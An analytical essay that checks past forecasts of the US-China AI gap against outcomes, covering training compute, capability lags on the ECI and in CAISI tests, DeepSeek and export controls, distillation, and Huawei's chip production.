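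A gap measured in years does not show how the ratio of training compute changes. The Chinese trend grows 2.9-fold a year, so a two-year lag in January 2025 put it at about an eighth of the trend elsewhere (2.9² ≈ 8.4). Because the trend elsewhere grows faster, the ratio would widen to about 23 by January 2027. The estimates for Grok 4 and Kimi K3 differ by a factor of 25, which is consistent with this, although Grok 4 is a US model from 2025 and Kimi K3 is a Chinese model released a year later.

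Training compute for the disclosed Chinese models has grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. It rose about 2.6-fold in the 22 months from Qwen2.5-72B to K3, or 1.7-fold a year. Part of the gap arises because Alibaba has not disclosed the size of its best models. Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem. DeepSeek's training compute rose 2.9-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.2-fold a year, and Moonshot's probably rose between threefold and sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3.

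The US lead in training runs is several times its lead in national compute, which is about seven to one. Chinese chips are spread across many developers, and *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites the phrase "Hundred Model War" from Chinese state media. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that US laboratories had one to two orders of magnitude more compute than Chinese ones (eWeek, *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was more than ten times that of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

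Strategy also affected the size of training runs. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, which interprets Moonshot's own account, developers of openly released models had spent two years improving what happens after pre-training, while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that pre-training had to catch up. DeepSeek's results support the view that size still matters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a significant gap on knowledge questions between V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, which took only about a quarter as much compute, and attributes the gap to the number of parameters.

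### When would China reach each threshold?

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of volunteers, has run several questions on the size of Chinese training runs. *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) set the threshold at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Thirteen people took part, and their combined forecast was July 3, 2024. Metaculus resolved the question as May 28, 2024. The question had opened on May 30, 2023, so the forecast wait was 400 days and the actual wait was 364, an error factor of 0.91. That is excellent if the forecasters settled on July 2024 early, but they could revise their answers, and the forecast would be much less impressive if they chose that date only about five weeks beforehand.

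Forecasters did worse on the next power of ten, 1e26 FLOP. Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) drew 14 forecasters between June 2023 and January 2025. They expected a Chinese developer to follow the first Western one after a median of 11.6 months, with the middle half of the distribution running from 6.6 to 16.1 months. If Grok 3 was the first Western model of that size, almost 22 months have passed without a Chinese one, so the error factor is already about 1.9 and will rise every month until a Chinese developer trains one. Counting from Grok 4 instead gives 17 months, which is still outside the middle half.

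Results should fall outside the middle half of a forecast half the time, so this one doesn't prove overconfidence. But there was already evidence against such a short lag when the question opened. PaLM had passed 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP 14 months earlier, and dschwarz and will_aldred were still asking when a Chinese model would. It eventually took 25 months. The trend Epoch AI calculated days after the 10^26 question closed also implied a lag of one and a half to two years.

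Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, set a stricter test. For its market *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China*, the run had to take place in China, and a credible report had to give its location and a valid calculation of its FLOP. The market had a deadline of January 1, 2025 and stood at 77% with nine traders. A version with a deadline two years later stood at 82% with five traders. *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* stood at 73% with 13 traders, some of them automated.

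| Run in China above | Before | Price | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2025 | 77% | 0.05 | 0.59 | No on published figures, yes on some estimates |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2026 | 57% | 0.18 | 0.32 | No known run |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2027 | 82% | 0.03 | 0.67 | Probably yes on size, location needs proof |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2027 | 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 | No known run, 26 days left |
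| 10^27 FLOP | 2028 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.19 | Open |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2030 | 66% | 0.12 | 0.44 | Open |

For the earliest deadline, 0.59 is the fair score because traders had agreed to rules that required a clear public calculation. The largest Chinese run that anyone could calculate from published figures in 2024 was Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A trader asked under the market whether GLM-4, a closed model from Zhipu, would count. 77% may still have been a good forecast of whether some Chinese company had actually done a large enough run.

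The two 10^26 prices look clearly wrong. Any run above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so prices of 73% for 10^26 and 82% for 10^25 together imply an 89% chance that China would pass 10^26 by the end of 2026 if it passed 10^25 by then. At Epoch AI's growth rate for China, that tenfold increase takes more than two years. The prices come from different times, though, so traders may never have held both views at once.

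With so few traders, one mistake can move the price. In 2026 an automated trader pushed the 10^26 market from 65% to 70% while arguing that DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, was at least 15% of the way to the threshold, when it was only 3% of the way. Another trader bet against a Chinese run partly because companies were moving their largest runs to Singapore and Malaysia, where the runs would not count.

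### Could a larger run have stayed secret?

China has the hardware for a training run of 10^26 operations. Blablová and Rahman rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at 754 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the older 910B at 376 trillion. If the chips at the Horinger campus sustained 30% of their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 47 days. A developer that has had use of the whole site since August 2026 could have finished such a run by now.

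Chinese companies mostly kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to serve finished models. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 had trained on Western hardware, and that Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. That has begun to change. According to China AI Dispatch's *The harder half*, the delivery company Meituan says it trained its trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. If those chips match Huawei's 910B and sustain 30% of their rated speed, the cluster would need three weeks for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and nearly seven months for one of 10^26.

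It seems likely that no Chinese training run has passed 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot advertised K3 as the first open model of its size, and a company that had trained a model several times larger would have a commercial reason to announce it. A government project or a model still in development might go unannounced, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that no larger run has taken place.

Secrecy affects US figures just as much. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 (2026) reports rumors of US models with 10 trillion parameters and notes that most of the numbers are not public. Forecasters once hoped that the US government would provide an authoritative source. On Metaculus, 32 forecasters put the chance that it would officially recognize a 10^26 run before 2026 at 90% (*Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained*, 2024). Metaculus annulled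 the question on January 20, 2025, weeks before Grok 3 appeared, so the forecast was never scored. That same day, President Trump had revoked the executive order that required developers to report runs of that size.

### The gap in 2030

The largest error is in a forecast for January 2030, which is still three years away. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) compares the largest model from non-authoritarian countries with the largest from authoritarian ones, in practice the United States and China. The median forecast from 23 forecasters was a difference of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the middle half ran from 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^26. Two other Metaculus snapshots give 2.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25, so the forecast has hardly moved.

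The difference between Grok 4 and K3 is already about 4.8 × 10^26, roughly 15 times the median. If China has an undisclosed run of 5 × 10^25, the difference is still about 14.5 times the median. The median could still prove right, since China has until 2030 to narrow the gap. If US developers train nothing larger than Grok 4, a Chinese developer would need a run with about 94% of Grok 4's compute. If US runs keep growing, the Chinese run would need to reach an even higher percentage of the largest US run's compute.

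The forecasters' median for 2030 may have come from the gap that already existed when the question opened in January 2025, though this is a guess. The largest US training run with published figures was then Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest Chinese one was Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the forecasters' median.

A difference between two growing quantities does not stay put, even when neither side gains on the other. Suppose US and Chinese runs had both merely doubled every year from January 2025. The United States would keep the same lead of about five to one, but after five years both runs, and the difference between them, would be 32 times as large:

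32 × 3.0 × 10^25 ≈ 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is almost twice the top of Metaculus's forecast range, 5 × 10^26, and the community gave only an 11.3% chance that the difference would exceed the top of the range. With Epoch AI's growth rates of 4.8 and 2.9, the difference would reach about 9.5 × 10^28, some 3,000 times the median. Such growth may well not last. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of those at the time of writing, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But the median would be right only if US scaling stopped or China almost caught up, and either would be a much bigger change than a slowdown.

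This mistake would have been harder to make if forecasters had been asked for the ratio between the two countries' largest runs. A forecaster can reasonably predict that a lead of five to one will persist, and will be wrong by a factor of five if it grows to 25 to one. A forecaster answering in FLOP also has to predict the size of the US run, and any error in that prediction multiplies the error in the ratio.

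### The next power of ten

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is still open. Forecasters give separate probabilities that a US and a non-US developer will publish a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. RAND, a US research organization, will resolve the question using developers' statements or, if there are none, Epoch AI's estimates. It therefore doesn't require press reports, a requirement that complicates the Manifold markets. A model counts regardless of where the chips used to train it are located.

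A US developer may already have passed 10^27 FLOP. TheWhiteBox's *Clarifying myths in the US vs China war*, a newsletter article, states that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos both did. Its figures need confirmation, because it also equates 10^27 with about 100 times GPT-4's compute, while the usual estimate for GPT-4 makes it 48 times. The claim is still plausible, since the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply growth of 3.9-fold a year, and at that rate US developers would have doubled Grok 4's compute by early 2026.

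To reach 10^27 FLOP, a Chinese developer would need about 50 times K3's assumed compute. At 2.9-fold growth a year, K3's successors would pass 10^26 FLOP around January 2028 and 10^27 around March 2030. Manifold's 44% chance of a 10^27 run inside China before 2028 therefore looks far too high, and its 66% chance for 2030 looks somewhat high. Blablová and Rahman predicted in July 2025 that China would remain at a substantial disadvantage in scaling for at least the rest of the decade, and the runs of the following 17 months support their prediction. Manifold's *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)* gives a 75% chance that the largest run as of the end of 2030 will have taken place in the United States. The other 25% includes runs by US companies in data centers abroad as well as runs in China.

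## Did DeepSeek prove the forecasts wrong?

In the winter of 2024–25 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released two models that trailed the best US ones by months, and the leading Chinese models since then have mostly trailed by months too. Forecasts of a long capability lag were therefore wrong, although the lag might be years if a model's quality depended only on the size of its training run. DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence that the export controls had failed, though many commentators drew that conclusion within days.

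### Years behind

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding reported in *Foreign Affairs* that researchers put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They were responding to the fear that regulating US AI companies would let China overtake the United States. According to CSET's summary, they called this fear overblown because Chinese systems lagged and relied heavily on American research.

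In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published the same month, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He didn't blame chips for the delay. In a review of 26 language models, he had found no Chinese equivalent of InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of improving a model's answers with human ratings. He also thought that researchers at Alibaba and Tencent had less freedom to experiment because they had to meet revenue targets.

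The most pessimistic estimate appeared in *Nature*, where O'Callaghan wrote in *US ban stifles China's AI progress* that China's AI sector "could be five to ten years behind", partly for lack of advanced chips. The article dates from after March 2024, since it refers back to Nvidia's market value passing $2 trillion that month. The wording is tentative, but few readers would have expected a gap of only months.

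### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning, so it had money for research without the revenue targets that Ding had described. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is V3 with further training by trial and error, which taught it to work through a problem in writing before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does. DeepSeek published the parameters of both models and detailed papers on how it made them. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day.

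DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1's, including the extra training on top of V3, at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, released almost two years before V3, probably took about six times as much compute as V3.

The technical report also gives the training cost that alarmed investors, $5.576 million, which covers 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour. The compute and the hours are consistent with each other, although some commentators called the numbers propaganda. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by 2.788 million hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, a third of an H800's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a large run. CSIS's *DeepSeek,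 Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), by Gregory Allen, adds that US university researchers had already reproduced some of DeepSeek's results.

The $5.6 million is the price of renting chips for one successful training run. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, salaries, the later training that produced R1, and the chips needed to serve users. DeepSeek was open in its paper about what the figure covered, as Allen points out, and people caused the confusion by comparing it with the entire budgets of American companies.

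High-Flyer's full stock of chips cost far more. The *Financial Times* reported that the fund had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, later estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, those chips equal about 28,000 H100e. The H100s would have been contraband. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek's owner had spent nearly 300 times the $5.6 million on hardware, but still had only about a seventh as much compute as xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, with 200,000 H100s.

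### Did the controls fail?

Critics of the controls argue that Washington withheld chips to hold Chinese AI back, but DeepSeek built an excellent model with a modest number of weakened ones, so withholding chips doesn't work. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, went further and argued that the restrictions had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

The first problem with this argument is that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for a year after the first rule. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of V3's design features make sense only as ways around the H800's slow links, which is good evidence that DeepSeek did use that chip. V3 is therefore strong evidence that the 2022 rule was poorly drafted, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a ban keeps good chips out.

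If supporters of the controls attribute every Chinese success to a loophole, no result could count against the policy. Models from 2025 and 2026 are a better test because H800 sales ended in 2023. Even so, their developers had H20s, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so nobody has yet seen a leading Chinese laboratory work for long without foreign hardware.

Zhang's claim about innovation is harder to assess. Chinese engineers did work on techniques that suited the H800, but every leading AI company was trying to save compute, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with fast computing before the controls existed. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. He concludes that DeepSeek continued this trend and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory did so.

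A rough check against Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) suggests that DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. The index combines many tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and two years of the trend would have cut the compute needed for that score to about a ninth. The March 2025 version of V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute but scored 137, well above GPT-4. American companies were making similar gains in efficiency, however. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored about the same as R1 and took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against R1's 4.0 × 10^24.

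DeepSeek's openness also helped its competitors. An improvement that doubles the value of every operation helps a company with 200,000 H100s and one with 28,000 in the same proportion, so the ratio of their effective computing power doesn't change. But the smaller company can now reach any fixed level of ability sooner. Efficiency gains therefore do little harm to a policy meant to keep the United States ahead, but a good deal of harm to one meant to keep China from ever building, say, a model that can break into computer networks.

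DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies had to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang said this before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so he may have overestimated the obstacle. But after R1's success, DeepSeek suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a shortage of computing capacity far more likely.

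Allen also suggests that without the controls China might already have been ahead of the United States in AI. This claim is untestable for the same reason as Zhang's.

### A large gap in compute and a short one in time

Critics of the forecasts have a stronger case than critics of the controls. The *Nature* article and others like it inferred a long lag in capability from a shortage of chips, and that inference failed. The clearest counterexample is Grok 3, which xAI released four weeks after R1. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train it, nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1. R1 still scored slightly higher on the index, with 139.3 to Grok 3's 138.7.

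Some of the failure follows from simple arithmetic. When compute grows exponentially, even a large ratio represents a fairly short time:

lag in years = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(growth per year)

The training compute of leading models was growing about 4.6-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI figures that Allen cites. Better methods added another factor of three, so "effective" compute was growing 13.8-fold a year. If Chinese developers learn the new methods as quickly as American ones, their lag should be calculated from the larger growth rate, which makes it shorter.

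| US lead in training compute | Lag if methods never improve | Lag if methods improve and both sides have them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 25 to 1 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 190 to 1 | 41 months | 24 months |
| 500,000 to 1 | 103 months | 60 months |

The first row is the gap between the Chinese and foreign trends in January 2025, and the second is the gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K3. A forecaster who saw a lead of 25 to one and ignored improvements in methods would predict a lag of about two years. A lag of five years would require a lead of half a million to one, which nobody had predicted, so the estimate of five to ten years could not have followed from the chip shortage alone. The table simplifies by treating hardware and methods as interchangeable.

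Even the lags in the right-hand column are too long. K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, while a ratio of 25 to one implies 15 months. The compute estimates may be wrong, or Grok 4 may have been inefficient. Post-training also accounts for more of a model's ability than it did in 2023, and Chinese developers have learned directly from American models.

### How long has the lag been?

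Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Measured against that average, the estimate of two to three years has an error factor of 0.19 to 0.29. Using the 14-month maximum instead raises the factor to at most 0.58. For the *Nature* range of five to ten years, the factor against the average is 0.06 to 0.12. Ding's lag for GPT-3 described the past, but projecting it forward would have given 0.29 to 0.39, better than either forecast. As forecasts, all three figures overstate the lag. Toner, Xiao and Ding were nevertheless right that the United States was ahead and would not soon lose its lead.

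The lag rises and falls around its average. It drops when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a month every month until the next one. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the ECI, a little above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released four months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December both scored slightly less than Qwen3, so by December the best of these Chinese scores was eight months behind the American frontier. Someone comparing the July and December lags could wrongly conclude that the controls had begun to work.

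The choice of tests matters at least as much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations and resembles the one behind the ECI. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

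probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. V4-Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. The two were close on well-known public tests, such as a set of graduate-level science questions (90% for V4-Pro and 96% for GPT-5.5). They were far apart on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language (44% and 78%), and on a set of abstract puzzles (46% and 79%). CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the puzzles aren't public either, so developers can't easily train for them.

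CAISI has an institutional interest in finding that China is behind. But its eight-month estimate is the more credible of the two, because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, which DeepSeek did not have to do.

| Date | Chinese model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | ECI | About 4 months |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 | ECI | About 4 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI | About 8 months |
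| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | About 6 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the results for K3 come from scaling01. The ECI lags for R1 and Qwen3 are measured from the last leading US model that each one beat.

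K3's two results differ because the indexes measure different things. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from tests of AI agents and short programming tasks, and K3 is very good at both. On hard mathematics, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking.

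Other measures from the same months also suggest a small gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found a performance gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). However, a percentage of a test score can't be converted into months, and gaps shrink automatically as the leaders approach 100%. Epoch AI found that the best openly released models, probably including GLM-5.2, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

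All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. scaling01 also estimated how long China would need to match the best American model of the time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. The trend for all Chinese models gave 11 months, while the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a little under nine. This forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one when the leader is speeding up, and it is the more useful of the two to a policymaker planning for when China has a model as good as Mythos.

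### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too by paying to use the stronger model and collecting its answers, though the more advanced methods require access to the model's internals.

DeepSeek very probably trained on OpenAI's models to some extent. Its early releases often answered that they were ChatGPT when users asked what model they were, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs of improper distillation. Text written by ChatGPT is all over the internet, so the answer alone could have an innocent explanation, but CSIS considered the evidence quite strong. Allen also credits DeepSeek with some new techniques, so copying can't account for everything.

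Distillation would help to explain why the lag has been short and why it has never reached zero. A Chinese developer that distills American models can skip much of the research behind them, but it cannot copy capabilities they do not yet have. The forecasters of 2023 had imagined each country advancing separately, at a speed set by its own chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They argue that the split between the two matters more than the lag, because it determines what would happen if American companies slowed down.

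Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese laboratories' progress. scaling01 found that leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute, and suggested distillation as one cause. The faster improvement could also have other causes, since following is easier than leading and developers can train for well-known tests. The analysis also covered the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic blames distillation for the narrowing gap and wants tighter export controls. Anthropic has a commercial reason to take this position, because it sells the models that Chinese firms are supposedly copying.

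Better evidence of how much distillation helps may come from what happens when it gets harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, distillation had been helping a good deal. But a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on November 19, so any slowdown in 2027 will have at least two possible causes.

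### Nine months, or parity with Fable?

In March 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Allen called it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls. That has held up, but it was a safe prediction, since the lag was then about four months and would have had to at least triple to prove him wrong. He also expected the controls to have their greatest effects later, as US companies installed far more and better chips. CNAS similarly said in July 2025 that the capability gap should widen. On the ECI, the gap was about four months at Qwen3's release that July and about five at K3's release a year later, so the controls had made little difference by then.

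Coverage became more pessimistic in November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

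The lag has been as long as 14 months, so a nine-month lag would not be new. K3's score was arguably about nine months behind already, since it matched those of American models from February or March, which were nine or ten months old by early December. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had moved the frontier to 166 points, about 10 above K3's preliminary 155.5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so 10 points is also about nine months of progress.

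Newer Chinese models have probably won some of that back. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on December 4 that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American one within 93 days, though it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The larger danger for China is the slower pace of releases. A developer that starts five months behind will be 11 months behind just before its next release if that takes six months, and 17 months behind if it takes a year. Releases from other Chinese developers in between would keep the national lag shorter.

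The forecasting group Sentinel has made the most testable prediction. In the summer of 2026 it gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027, the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. K3 fell 4.5 points short in July, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's pace. The slower trend that scaling01 fitted to all Chinese models reaches 161 in early March 2027. Sentinel's 73% was sensible given those trends, but it looks a little high after November's news, since Z.ai's next large model may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

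In April Sentinel's forecasters had also given December 15, 2026 as the average date for an open model as capable as Mythos, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. A delay of several months would barely count against a range that wide. It could count more against the March forecast, which would get a Brier score of 0.07 if a Chinese model reaches 160 in time and 0.53 if none does. Sentinel told a reader that a chip shortage was the thing most likely to stop the trend.

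## How well did anyone predict Huawei's chip production?

Forecasters disagreed about whether Huawei could make up for China's shortage of foreign chips. Some expected the controls to cripple advanced chipmaking in China, while others thought they would give Chinese designers a protected market in which to catch up with Nvidia. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the most that a senior US official had predicted in the middle of that year. But its 2026 production will add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

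### Two opposite forecasts

Allen's October 2022 analysis for CSIS argued in detail that the controls would cripple China's chip industry. He wrote that no advanced chip factory anywhere could do without US equipment, and that many machines needed the maker's own engineers on site to keep running. The most exposed company was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of logic chips, which do the computing. He wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometers (nm) only that year. (The number refers to a generation of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors.) The US government cut off even older equipment for that production line, which Allen read as an attempt to put it out of business.

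His own, more hedged prediction was that SMIC's advanced factories might have to slow or halt production, and that even if they kept going, other Chinese factories were unlikely to join them soon. He also noted that China had been buying chipmaking tools far faster than demand justified, and that nobody yet knew what the stockpile would be worth. Some commentary that month described the whole industry as collapsing. By April 2023 the tone was calmer, and Rhodium Group, a research firm, wrote of a "heavy blow" that still left China ample room to grow in older kinds of chip.

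The opposite forecast was that a ban on AI chip sales to China would help Chinese designers improve their chips by sending them Nvidia's customers. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China before the controls. Chinese designers sold little because their chips were worse, and their chips stayed worse partly because they sold too little to pay for improvements or attract programmers. Allen accepted this argument only for a ban that still allowed China to buy chipmaking tools and design software.

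Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, became the best-known advocate of the forecast that the controls would backfire. In May 2023 he said that if China can't buy chips from the United States, "they'll just build it themselves" (Washington Examiner, *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says*, 2023). He cited the many Chinese start-ups designing GPUs and the "quite massive" resources behind them, the South China Morning Post reported. That September, SemiAnalysis argued that the restrictions would not ultimately keep China from breaking through. In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure" that had given Chinese companies energy and government support, Semafor reported. He also said that spring that China was "right behind us", a remark that Blablová and Rahman later quoted and disputed.

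Huang had an obvious commercial interest, and he gave no numbers or dates. But two of his claims can be checked against production. He said that Chinese companies would make AI chips in large numbers and that they had nearly caught up.

### The 7 nm phone chip

The predictions of collapse were wrong. On August 29, 2023, less than 11 months after the first rule, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a follow-up to Allen's analysis, concluded that SMIC's best technology had advanced even though the policy was meant to push it back.

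Their view of SMIC was also out of date. According to the same follow-up, SMIC was selling simple 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, three months before the rule, and had been working on the better process used for the phone since at least early 2020. An analyst who believed that SMIC had only just mastered 14 nm was therefore underestimating its abilities.

SMIC could get that far because it had bought most of the equipment legally. Factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their 14 nm tools at 7 nm. A US rule from December 2020 presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and hardly any items met that test. From November 2020 to April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licenses worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. SMIC could not get extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are made in the Netherlands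 and print the finest patterns. But the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, had reached 7 nm mass production by 2018 without EUV, and SMIC followed the same route. Japan and the Netherlands, which dominate important parts of the equipment market, announced their own controls only in May and June 2023.

Allen's point about dependence on foreign tools held up better. Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that all of China's toolmakers together could produce less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm factory. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage memory, had to abandon its plans for a 232-layer chip, though perhaps only temporarily.

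### A ceiling of 200,000

The best-documented numerical forecast came much later, on June 12, 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified to a House subcommittee. He put Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, and expected most or all of them to go to companies in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

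Huawei had reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, so Kessler's ceiling allowed for no growth in the number of chips. Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000 of the 910B and the newer 910C in 2025. Blablová and Rahman, who cite both figures, suspected it might miss the target because industry sources thought fewer of SMIC's chips worked than press reports suggested.

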